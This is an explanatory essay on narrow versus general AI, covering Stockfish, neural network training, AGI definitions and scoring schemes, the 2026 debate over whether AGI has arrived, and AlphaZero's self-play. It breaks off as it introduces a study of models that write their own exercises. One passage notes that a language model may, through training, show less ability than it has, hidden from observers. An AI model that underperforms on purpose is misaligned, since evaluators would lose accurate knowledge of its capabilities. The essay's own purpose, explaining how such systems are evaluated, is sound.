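# Narrow and General AI, and What Observers Can Know of a System's Knowledge and Decisions

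## Narrow AI, general AI and the outside observer

A narrow AI system is competent at one task or a small family of tasks, such as playing chess or spotting tumours on a scan. A general AI system is competent across many unlike tasks and can learn new ones. The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually also implies that the system can match people at most mental work. According to IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence*, there is no agreed test for whether a system has reached AGI.

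An observer is anyone who judges a system from outside, whether a developer, evaluator, regulator or user. Observers want to find out what a system can do, what information it has and how it will act. This is hard for narrow systems as well as general ones.

### A chess engine and a language model

Stockfish is a free, open-source chess engine, a program that takes a chess position and returns a move. Its search works through possible moves, the replies to them, and the replies to those. Its evaluation scores the position at the end of each sequence, and the engine picks the move that leaves it best off if the opponent replies well.

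Current versions of Stockfish evaluate positions with a small neural network. The developers trained version 19's network on hundreds of billions of positions, all scored by a strong network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that learned chess by playing against itself. The Stockfish network learned to reproduce those scores.

Stockfish takes a chess position and returns only a move, a score and an expected line of play. It cannot answer a question about French grammar, or even about draughts, because its only input is a chess position. At chess, it is better than any person. Its developers put its Elo rating (a number that predicts match scores from past results) above any human's, and version 15.1 was rated at more than 4,000 on some rating lists.

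A general-purpose language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT or Claude, starts from different material, an enormous body of mostly human writing. In a stage called pretraining, its developers train it to predict the next piece of text. Further training turns it into an assistant that follows instructions. Since people can put almost any mental task into words, the same model can translate a letter, look for a bug in a program, draft a lease or comment on a chess opening. If a user explains the rules of a newly invented card game, the model can often play that too. Its developers could not have listed every such task in advance.

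That makes it general AI in the sense of breadth, though breadth comes in degrees. In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel concedes that no real-world intelligence, including a human's, will ever be totally general. Pennachin and Goertzel, in *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, point out that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract but do much better when the same problem is presented as a familiar social situation. Whether language models are general in a more demanding sense remains in dispute. One recurring argument in the IEEE overview is that their breadth comes from the size of their training data, and that they lack the reasoning needed to solve genuinely new problems.

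### Where the terms come from

The founders of AI wanted to build general systems, and one early program was called the General Problem Solver. It broke a goal into smaller and smaller subgoals until simple rules of thumb could solve them. According to Pennachin and Goertzel, the program could solve the Towers of Hanoi and puzzles in which letters stand for digits, but it did no learning, and its rigid method limited what it could solve. Most researchers moved on to specialised problems. When Pennachin and Goertzel wrote, most of the field was what they called "narrow AI", programs that show intelligence "in one or another specialized area", such as chess.

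The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in a 1997 paper about weapons, *Nanotechnology and International Security*, by Mark Gubrud of the University of Maryland. He used the phrase for systems that rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can take over in essentially any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need a human mind. His examples include managing a mine and planning a battle. His test was whether a system could replace a human mind in such work, and he added that these systems "do not have to be 'conscious'".

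Few people noticed the term in Gubrud's paper. It spread only after Shane Legg, who did not know of the paper, proposed the term to Ben Goertzel as a book title. Goertzel recalls that he and his co-editor Cassio Pennachin had been calling the book "Real AI", knew that this title would cause trouble, and emailed friends to ask for a better one. He dates the exchange to "2002 or so" and the book to 2005. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), which Legg co-authored, gives 2001 for the exchange and 2007 for the book. The name also had a link to psychology, where "general intelligence", or the g factor, is what IQ tests aim to measure.

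Goertzel had rejected the existing terms, "weak" and "strong" AI. "Weak" seemed an unfair label for programs like Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which played chess well, and "strong AI" already had a meaning in philosophy.

That meaning comes from Searle (1980), in *Minds, brains, and programs*. Searle defines weak AI as the view that computers are a powerful tool for studying the mind, and strong AI as the view that a computer with the right program literally is a mind, with understanding and other mental states. Both views are about minds, not about how many tasks a program can do. Searle argued against believers in strong AI who held that a quite limited program from Yale understood short stories. The program could answer questions about a story, such as whether a man who stormed out of a restaurant had eaten his burnt hamburger.

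Searle replied with the Chinese room. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a locked room with a rulebook in English. People pass in Chinese symbols, the man looks up which symbols to pass back, and in time his answers become indistinguishable from a native speaker's. Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding, since the man runs one and still understands no Chinese. Defenders of strong AI answered that the man is only a part, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and scratch paper understands. Searle responded that if the man memorised the rulebook and did the work in his head, he would be the whole system and still understand no Chinese. The two sides disagree about whether the man's lack of understanding shows that the process he carries out lacks it too. More good answers in Chinese cannot resolve this, because someone outside the room sees the same answers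 either way.

So a system could be general in Gubrud's sense and have no mind in Searle's. Later writers have blurred this distinction. Ray Kurzweil used "strong AI" for roughly what Goertzel calls AGI, and Pennachin and Goertzel wrote of an AGI with "its own thoughts, worries, feelings". Gubrud's definition is more useful to an observer, because a machine that can plan a battle matters whether or not it feels anything.

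### What training leaves behind

Stockfish's evaluator and a language model are both neural networks, which is to say long chains of simple arithmetic. Each unit in a network takes numbers $x_1, \dots, x_n$ from the units before it, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on the total, typically after a step such as replacing negative totals with zero:

$$a = \max(0,\; w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

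The numbers $w$ and $b$ are the network's weights, which stay fixed once training is over. The result $a$ is an activation, and it changes with every input. A large language model has many billions of weights.

Training sets them. The weights start out random. The training program feeds in an example, measures the error $E$ in the output, works out for each weight whether a small increase would make the error larger or smaller, and shifts the weight slightly in the helpful direction:

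$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

Here $\eta$ is a small step size. For the chess network, the error is the gap between its score and Leela's. In pretraining, the error is large when the model gave a low probability to the text that came next. The program repeats this step a very large number of times.

Sometimes there is no correct answer to copy, but the result can still be graded, for example by whether the system won a game, whether its program passed the tests, or whether a person preferred its reply. Developers turn the grade into a number, called the reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make outputs with high rewards more likely. The reward is a quantity in the update rule, not a wage paid to the system.

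Developers choose the data, the error measure and the reward, but not the weights, and they cannot read off from the weights what the system has learned. In Cyc, a project that Doug Lenat began in the 1980s to give a computer common sense, staff typed in facts one at a time in a logical notation, so anyone can look up whether it contains a given fact. A language model that can name the capital of France has no such entry. It computes the answer using a great many weights, many of which also contribute to answers about cooking or tax law. A single weight of 0.37 means nothing apart from the units it connects. Even the full list of weights is partly arbitrary, because swapping two units in a layer, along with their connections, changes the list but leaves every output the same.

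### Three questions about one system

People naturally say that a language model "knows" the capital of France, just as they say that an automatic door knows when to open because of its photoelectric cell. Searle distrusted such talk and thought the door example was a metaphor that proves nothing. A weaker working definition avoids this dispute by saying that a system knows something if it carries the information in a form it can use to answer or act correctly. The door knows exactly one fact in this sense. A fact in a file that the program never opens does not count. The definition does not cover understanding or consciousness, and philosophers have proposed stricter criteria for saying that a machine believes something.

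An observer can ask what a system can do, what it knows, and what it will decide. The answers are often related, but an observer can't always infer one from another, as the example of Stockfish shows.

The engine has a Skill Level setting, from 0 to 20, that can be lowered so that people can sometimes beat it. According to Stockfish's *UCI & Commands*, a lower setting makes the engine work out several candidate moves and then, with a certain probability, play a weaker one. When it does, the better move is still in the program's memory. An observer who sees only the board would conclude that the engine is a mediocre player that missed the best move, and would be wrong about both its ability and its knowledge. The observer would be right to predict more mediocre chess, but only until someone changes the setting.

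A highly capable system can also have gaps in its knowledge. In a chess fortress, the side with fewer pieces sets up a defence that the stronger side can never break, so the game is a draw. In the notes for version 18, Stockfish's developers report that it evaluates fortresses "significantly better than previous versions". Earlier versions therefore misjudged fortresses more often, even though they were already rated above any human.

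Burnell and colleagues make a similar distinction for AI in general, between what a system can do and what it tends to do, such as how willing it is to take risks. They leave those tendencies out of their proposal for measuring AGI and call for separate tools to assess them. The gap between ability and choice comes from a documented setting in Stockfish, but in a language model it can come from training, with no setting to inspect.

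### What each observer can see

A user sees outputs, such as the moves on the board or the replies in a chat window. This is a small sample, and the user's own requests determine what is in it.

An evaluator sees test results, which are more systematic and still need care. Under the Elo system, a player with a lead of $d$ rating points should score on average

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

per game, counting a draw as half. A lead of two points predicts 50.3%, which is very hard to tell from an even match. Stockfish's developers accordingly say that an accurate comparison at this level typically takes tens of thousands of games. They also warn that ratings from different pools of opponents are difficult to compare. All this is for a game with fixed rules and an undisputed winner.

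Language models are messier to evaluate because the product people use is a model plus instructions, tools and sometimes calls to other AI systems. Burnell and colleagues note that companies often do not disclose the inner workings of these products, and recommend testing the whole system. They acknowledge that the score then depends partly on the equipment around the model, as if a person were judged more intelligent for having a calculator.

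A developer also sees the weights and the training records, and can record every activation while the system runs. Regulators usually depend on what developers and evaluators tell them. These differences in access are real for most commercial models but hardly exist for Stockfish, because its developers release the code, tools and data for free, and any patient user can get the same access they have. The weights are a very large table of numbers. Having them makes it possible to run experiments on a network, and researchers have learned to extract some information from activations, but a person who has the weights is still far from understanding them.

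### Breadth, strength and opacity

People tend to picture AI on a single scale, with simple and transparent narrow programs at one end and powerful, inscrutable general ones at the other. The history of Stockfish does not fit that picture. Its evaluation was once a formula that programmers wrote by hand, with so much for a knight and so much off for an exposed king. A neural network joined the formula in 2020, and version 12, the first release to include it, played significantly better than any before. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, version 16 dropped the hand-written formula altogether in June 2023. The engine did the same single task throughout. It grew stronger, and its judgement of a position became much harder for a person to follow. (Its choice of move was never easy to follow, given how many positions the search goes through.)

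Cyc's entries cover far more of ordinary life than chess does, and people who know the notation can read them. Pennachin and Goertzel still judged that Cyc "just scratches the surface" of the knowledge an intelligent mind needs.

Opacity does less harm in a narrow system. Stockfish can only output chess moves. An observer can use the rules to tell whether a move is legal and the result of the game to check its quality, without knowing how Stockfish chose it. A language model can give advice on a medical dose or write a change to a bank's software, and often no comparable result shows whether the answer was right.

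## How generality is defined and measured

Stockfish is plainly narrower than a language model, but measuring how much narrower requires choosing which tasks count, how to score each task and how to combine the scores. Researchers make these choices very differently. One definition puts GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, more than halfway to AGI, while another calculation from nearly the same figures puts it about a quarter of the way there.

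### Every environment at once

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI to Goertzel, later worked with Marcus Hutter on a definition of intelligence that applies to any machine. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) defines intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". An agent here is anything that chooses actions, and an environment is anything that responds to those actions with an observation and a reward, a number between 0 and 1.

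One example is a game in which a player tosses two coins, guesses how many heads will come up, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best plan is to guess one head every time, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, a player who keeps count will notice and change the guess. Almost any game, exam or puzzle can be described this way, because the environment includes the goal as a rule for when to give a reward.

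The score of an agent $\pi$ is then a sum over environments:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

$E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V_\mu^\pi$ is the total reward the agent $\pi$ can expect to collect in $\mu$. Legg and Hutter include only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment with a shortest description of 10 bits gets a weight of $2^{-10}$, about one in a thousand, and one with a shortest description of 20 bits gets about one in a million. The weights sum to at most 1, so the score $\Upsilon$ lies between 0 and 1.

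Legg and Hutter gave simple environments more weight because they wanted to build in Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10, which is the correct answer on IQ tests. But the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces 2, 4, 6, 8, followed by 58. With these weights, an agent that bets on simple patterns will, on average, collect more reward.

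The measure separates narrow from general systems by scoring performance across many environments rather than a system's best single performance. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion, does superbly in the chess environment, but chess takes many bits to describe, so its weight is tiny, and Deep Blue earns little reward in any other environment. Legg and Hutter compare it with a crude learner that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed, and that usually repeats whatever brought the most reward. The crude learner scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit trivial regularities in a huge number of environments.

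Nobody can compute $\Upsilon$, because finding the shortest program for an environment would mean checking what all the shorter programs produce. Some of those programs never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. This is the halting problem, and *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) gives it as the reason universal intelligence is incomputable. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) develops a version that a computer can estimate, and states that the original is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

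*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out a problem that would remain even with a good approximation. Environments of 100 bits or less determine almost the whole score, even though almost all environments are more complex than that. A hundred bits is about twelve characters of ordinary text, which is too few to state the rules of chess or describe any job.

The other problem is that $K$ depends on the reference machine, roughly the programming language used to write the descriptions. Legg and Hutter think this matters little, because switching languages adds at most a constant number of bits, the length of a translation program. But the weights shrink exponentially with $K$, so a constant of 20 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. If the language had chess built in as a single instruction, chess would be a very simple environment with a large weight,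 and Deep Blue would score as rather intelligent.

### Skill that training can buy

Legg and Hutter ask whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult, a question that divides nearly all the later definitions. The adult can do more, but the child learns faster. They answer that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience, and that intelligence means adapting quickly. Their formula does not quite capture this, because it scores only what an agent does. An agent that works out an environment for itself gets the same score as one whose builder programmed in the answers.

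The distinction between a system's skill and the process that produced it is central to François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). Some of the skill may come from priors, which are knowledge the builders put in, and some from experience, such as training data. With unlimited priors or experience, a system can reach high skill at any number of tasks and still have almost no ability to generalise. An extreme case would be a table listing the correct answer to every question on the test. Stockfish's network, trained on hundreds of billions of scored positions, is a milder case. Its strength at chess is no evidence of how well it would handle a new game.

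Chollet therefore defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of the generalisation. Roughly, this is the ratio of generalisation difficulty to priors plus experience. Suppose two programs that know nothing about a card game each play a hundred practice games. If one then wins 70% of its matches and the other 55%, the first is more intelligent at this task. If the weaker program reached 70% after a million games, it would be as skilled as the first but still less intelligent by Chollet's definition.

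Exam results are hard to interpret. A language model that passes a law exam may have reasoned its way to the answers, or its training data may have included thousands of similar questions, and outsiders usually cannot inspect that data. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to avoid this difficulty by giving test-takers problems they have not seen before.

The definition is difficult to apply exactly. Its formal version uses algorithmic information theory and, like Kolmogorov complexity, cannot be computed in general. There is also no agreed way to measure the priors and experience of a model pretrained on a large part of the internet.

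*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. Observers also have a practical reason to look beyond learning efficiency. Someone deciding whether to let a system advise on medication needs to know how good its advice is, and a system that learned slowly but became very good may be the better choice.

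### Two axes

Levels of AGI, a framework presented by Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind in 2023, separates how well a system performs from how wide a range of tasks it performs on. Its performance levels correspond to percentiles of human performance. Stockfish would be at the very top for performance and near the bottom for breadth. A chatbot can do a far wider range of tasks, but its performance varies from task to task.

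Having two axes prevents the common mistake of treating better chess as progress towards general AI, but it does not show how to count tasks. Translating from French and translating from German could count as one task or two. It is also not obvious where to place a system that beats 99% of people at legal questions but does worse than a child at reading a clock. Burnell and colleagues, including Morris, say it remains unclear how to tell how far AI systems are from matching human cognitive abilities.

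### A score out of a hundred

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, October 2025) defines AGI as an AI that can match or exceed a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. It measures ten domains of ability based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test results tend to rise and fall together. Each domain is worth ten points, and the points are added into a single score, where 100% means AGI. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

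| Domain | Sample task | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve problems in geometry and calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Plan a trip around fixed dates and flights | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Say whether two sequences of tones match | 2 | 4 |
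| Long-term memory storage | Recall a grocery list from an earlier session | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Say which flat pattern folds into a cube | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Draw circles quickly with a mouse | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

A later paper gives GPT-5's total as 58%, but the ten published scores add up to 57.

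The profile is much more informative than the total. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing new memories. It also scored zero out of four on avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. One test question is about Napoleon's campaign in South Africa, which never took place. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a small part of the reasoning domain in which the test-taker must work out an unstated rule for sorting cards from being told only "right" or "wrong". These results are for models from 2023 and 2025, so they don't show how the systems of late 2026 would score.

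Hendrycks and colleagues describe tasks, give some examples, and leave people to grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. This makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the test. It also means that two careful graders can arrive at different totals, which the researchers accept.

Evaluators must also decide whether to count a system's tools. Developers can partly make up for a model's missing memory by feeding it very long documents, and for its unreliable recall by letting it search the web. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and think they create an illusion of generality. That view conflicts with Burnell and colleagues' advice to test the whole system, including its tools. A chatbot that saves notes on every conversation and rereads them the next morning could have a terrible memory by the first standard and a decent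 one by the second, even if evaluators agreed about what it did.

### Averages and bottlenecks

Adding up the domains assumes that a strength in one can make up for a weakness in another. Take a system that scores 100% in nine domains and 0% in the tenth. Its arithmetic mean is

$$\frac{9 \times 100 + 0}{10} = 90$$

The geometric mean multiplies the scores and takes the tenth root:

$$\left(100^9 \times 0\right)^{1/10} = 0$$

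A second system that scores 60% in every domain has an arithmetic and a geometric mean of 60%. The lopsided system therefore ranks well ahead of it by arithmetic mean but last by geometric mean.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that the arithmetic mean is too generous. Mental abilities depend on one another, he says, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs somewhere to store what one has learned. A severe weakness in one place should therefore hold back the whole system. His remedy uses a family of averages:

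$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here $s_1, \dots, s_n$ are the domain scores, and $p$ sets how much strengths can compensate for weaknesses. At $p = 1$ the formula gives the ordinary average. As $p$ approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as $p$ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the lowest single score. Fourati averages the result over all $p$ from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-4 a score of 7% and GPT-5 a score of 24%. The imaginary system with nine perfect domains and one zero would get about 36%.

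Fourati's table gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16, but the correct value is zero because the model scored zero for memory storage. His calculation replaces every zero with a tiny constant to keep the formula from breaking down. If that constant were a million times smaller, the 16 would drop to about 4 with no change in the model. The headline 24% depends less on the constant and would be about 22% without it.

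A deeper problem with letting one zero make the total zero is that some people would also get a total of zero. An adult born profoundly deaf might score zero for auditory processing and so get a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that this person lacked general intelligence.

The result also depends on how finely one divides the list of abilities, because a longer list of smaller abilities is more likely to include a score of zero. In Fourati's appendix, for example, GPT-5 gets 70% for on-the-spot reasoning with an ordinary average of that ability's parts, 19% with a weighted geometric mean and about 5% with an unweighted one.

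Fourati supports his scores by noting that they are close to results on some hard benchmarks. GPT-5 solved between 10% and 18% of ARC-AGI-2, depending on the version, and GPT-4 got about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. This is weak evidence, because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of an adult's mental abilities are different quantities, and a handful of matches could easily be luck.

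The point about bottlenecks still holds, and Hendrycks and colleagues made it themselves. They warn that a system with a total score of 90% but no long-term memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the total.

### Profiles without a total

Burnell and colleagues' framework, which Google DeepMind published in March 2026, lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or movement), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge and control of one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of these. The framework does not combine the results into a total score.

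An evaluation would have three stages. First, evaluators give the system a wide set of tasks for each faculty, keeping the tasks private so that developers can't train on them, and an independent party checks the results. Next, they give the same tasks, under the same conditions, to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. Finally, they calculate the percentage of those people the system outperforms for each faculty. Because a model's answers to the same question can vary widely between attempts, each result also needs a margin of error.

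Comparing a system with a sample of people who took the same test fixes a weakness in earlier proposals, which relied on unmeasured standards such as "well-educated adult". Burnell and colleagues suggest that a system above the median in all ten faculties would probably do well in many real-world settings, and that one at the 99th percentile in all ten could match almost anyone in the sample.

Even the median standard is strict, because far fewer than half of people would be above the median in all ten faculties. If the faculties were independent, only one person in 1,024 would be. The true share is higher because people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. A machine could therefore miss this standard and still have a more even profile than most people in the sample.

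The framework has not yet produced scores for real systems, and its published profiles describe hypothetical ones. There are few good tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that some human faculties may be irrelevant to machines, and that machines may have abilities with no human counterpart.

### Is general AI already here?

Some researchers were still designing tests for general intelligence when *Nature* published a comment in February 2026 arguing that current language models already have it by reasonable standards. The comment, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), was written by two philosophers, a linguist and a computer scientist. It starts from a common informal definition of a generally intelligent system as one that can do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can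 do.

Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers, according to Johnson's account for the University of California. The lowest is the Turing test level, meaning basic literacy and passable conversation. In a 2025 experiment, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, much more often than they judged the actual humans to be. The next tier includes gold-medal results at olympiads and PhD-level problems in several fields. The highest requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make. Chen and colleagues think that leading models have reached the lower two tiers.

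Chen and colleagues rely on what philosophers call an inference to the best explanation. We listen to other people, watch them solve problems, and conclude that they are intelligent because nothing else explains their behaviour as well. We do this without looking inside their heads to verify that they understand. Chen and colleagues want to judge machines the same way. A pocket calculator does not qualify as generally intelligent because it can do only one kind of thing, however well. The researchers say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every subject, or a brain built like ours.

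Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, replied with Quattrociocchi and Capraro in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*. They argue that a benchmark isolates one skill under controlled conditions, while general intelligence means flexible competence when conditions change. Developers have strong financial reasons to train on material that resembles the tests. They add that the Turing test can reward tricks, and that some programs have passed it by exploiting the judges' gullibility.

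A third group thinks both sides have the wrong goal. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), including the AI pioneer Yann LeCun, argue that humans are not general either. They say that evolution shaped people for a limited set of tasks, which people mistake for all possible tasks. Even Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the greatest chess player ever, is bad at chess compared with computers. On this view, researchers should build systems that quickly learn to specialise.

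### Disagreements about facts

Experiments can make progress on the part of this dispute that is about how the systems behave. Chen and colleagues, like their critics, regard flexible competence as the mark of general intelligence, so both sides face the question of how much of its performance a model keeps when its situation changes.

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite medical studies in which models kept giving accurate answers after researchers removed key information, which suggests that the models had not been using that information. Small changes to the questions also made the models' performance unstable. In another study, models and people rated the reliability of news sources and often agreed. Where the evidence was thin or conflicting, the people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models usually gave a confident classification, even when the uncertainty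 was stated in the material.

These findings count against the systems the researchers tested, and they are good reasons to distrust a benchmark score taken alone. They don't settle whether models are generally intelligent because, as Chen and colleagues point out, people also rely on shortcuts and speak confidently when they are wrong. Findings like these also go out of date. Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that models struggle with long chains of reasoning and need people to set up and correct their work, but both claims are about particular models and can be tested again on later ones.

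Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, and reports that only a minority of firms see worthwhile returns. The productivity figure is a forecast, and a company can fail to profit from a capable system for many reasons, such as being unwilling to reorganise its work.

### Disagreements about the word

Other parts of the dispute would remain even if everyone accepted the same test results, such as how much GPT-5's zero for long-term memory should count against it. In a comment on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, David Duffy compared language models to patients with Korsakoff's syndrome, a disorder that damages memory. He does not think such a deficit means someone lacks general intelligence. Fourati would mark the same system down heavily, even if the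 two agreed on every fact about what it remembers.

People also disagree about whether intelligence depends on the speed of learning. Language models need vastly more text than a child does to learn a language. Chen and colleagues reply that intelligence is the ability a learner ends up with, and that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a single year. Chollet, and Goldfeder and colleagues, think speed is what should be measured. Elisa Freschi, another commenter, uses the difference to make a factual claim about how children and models learn. She thinks a gap this large is evidence that children recognise patterns in a way that models do not.

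The two sides mostly agree on how autonomously current models act. Chen and colleagues accept that these models do not form independent goals, and that even coding agents typically act only after a user starts a task. They compare the models to the Oracle of Delphi, which could be wise without ever speaking first. Will Conner, also commenting on the post, finds it plausible that general intelligence includes forming new goals in response to new situations, and complains that an analogy does not answer this.

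Chen and colleagues also deny that general intelligence needs a body. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthetic speech, and his intelligence was not in doubt. Daniel Story points out that their definition refers to what humans can do, and that some human cognitive tasks involve moving around. He finds it puzzling to define AGI by human abilities and then dismiss an inconvenient ability as an "anthropocentric bias". The essay *Turing cycles* (2026) finds a similar shift in their argument, from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence", and considers the question a bigger problem than the answer.

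Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that AGI originally meant robust and flexible competence, and that later writers reduced it to benchmark results or economic value. But Gubrud's 1997 definition, which they cite and whose examples include mines and battles, is much closer to economic usefulness. They also rely on Legg and Hutter, whose formula measures only behaviour and places no limits on an agent's inner workings. This fits poorly with their criticism of opponents for judging by behaviour alone.

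Searle used the Chinese room to question whether behaviour can prove understanding. The philosopher Tim Maudlin, in the same comment thread, questions whether it can prove intelligence. He imagines a giant table that lists a suitable reply to every possible conversation. The table would pass any typed test, but no one would call it intelligent. He concludes that an inference to the best explanation must use everything one knows about the cause. Shoppers can recognise fruit at a glance, but they should look harder if they learn that a factory has been making convincing imitations. Similarly, knowing that a person has a normal human brain and no hidden phone is relevant to judging their intelligence, as is knowing that engineers built the machine when judging a machine's.

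Chen and colleagues can answer that no real system is such a table, since it would be larger than the visible universe. Maudlin accepts that it would be that large but says its size doesn't matter, because the example only has to show that something unintelligent can give good answers. If so, inferring intelligence from a model's good answers requires evidence about how the model produces them.

Whether humans count as general depends largely on how broadly the word is defined. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered LeCun by distinguishing general intelligence from universal intelligence. In his view, a human brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time and memory and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. Both statements can be true, because Hassabis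 is describing what a brain could learn without those limits, while Goldfeder and colleagues are describing what it can do with them.

Goldfeder and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to specialise, the "no free lunch" theorem, under which no learning method beats every other on all problems. The theorem is less damaging to general AI than they suggest, because it gives equal weight to all possible problems, and the overwhelming majority of these have no pattern to learn. Legg and Hutter's weights avoid this by favouring simple, patterned environments. The resource argument is stronger. A system that has to both predict protein structures and fold laundry will probably be worse at proteins than a system of the same size that does nothing else, though developers have to measure how much worse.

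"Superhuman adaptable intelligence", proposed as a replacement for AGI, describes a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans cannot do. It is measured by how quickly the system learns. The proposal leaves the definition of "useful" for others to debate, so an evaluator would still have to decide which tasks to include.

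## Learning without human input

Some researchers are trying to automate even the choice of tasks, with systems that set their own problems and learn from the results. People often describe such systems as learning "without human input", which can mean four different things:

- **No human examples.** The training data contains nothing that people wrote, said or played.
- **No human-set tasks.** The system picks the problems it practises on.
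- **No human verifier.** No person, and no program trained on people's judgements, decides whether an answer was right.
- **No human-set goal.** Nobody outside the system chose what counts as success.

A goal differs from a verifier. In chess, the goal is checkmate, and the verifier is the code that detects when checkmate has happened. A system can meet any one of the four conditions and fail the other three.

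### AlphaZero

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) without training on human games. Leela Chess Zero, the engine that scored Stockfish's training positions, learns the same way, through a loop of search, self-play and network updates.

The program has a neural network with weights $\theta$. For any position, the network outputs a probability $p_a$ for each legal move $a$ and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts the result of the game. Before training, both outputs are useless.

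Before each move, the program searches ahead in about 800 passes. Each pass follows a line of moves, favouring those that the network rates as likely, that led to good positions on earlier passes, or that the search has rarely tried. When the line reaches a new position, the network estimates its value, and the program uses that estimate to update the value of every move in the line. The share of passes that went through each possible next move gives a second set of probabilities, $\pi_a$. These are usually better than the network's own because the search has examined what could follow each move.

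The program plays both sides of a full game this way, choosing moves according to $\pi$. The rules then give the result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, seen from the side to move. For every position in the game, the training program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss:

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 \;-\; \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a \;+\; c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Suppose the network predicted 0.2 for a position and the side to move went on to win. The squared error is $(1 - 0.2)^2 = 0.64$. Suppose also that the network gave the two legal moves probabilities of 30% and 70%. If the search sent 600 of its 800 passes through the first move, $\pi$ is 75% and 25%, and the middle term is about 0.99. It would drop to 0.56 if the network's probabilities matched the search's. The last term, with a small constant $c$, discourages very large weights.

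So the network learns to predict immediately what the search needed 800 passes to find, and the next search starts from better predictions. The network and the search could reinforce each other's mistakes, but the result $z$ works against this because it comes from the rules, not from the network's estimates. DeepMind reported that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against a 2016 version of Stockfish.

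AlphaZero used no human examples and no human verifier, but people supplied the rules, the winning condition, a way to encode the board, and the design of the network and the search. They also set its task, playing one particular game, and its goal, winning. The method relies on rules that a computer can apply millions of times with very little computation, and no such rules exist for drafting a lease.

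### A model that writes its own exercises

Computer code is one of the few broad subjects in which work is easy to check automatically, because a computer can run a program to see what it does. Developers already use reinforcement learning, which is training on rewards, to train language models on maths and coding problems with checkable answers. People usually have to collect the problems, but in *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) had the model write them.

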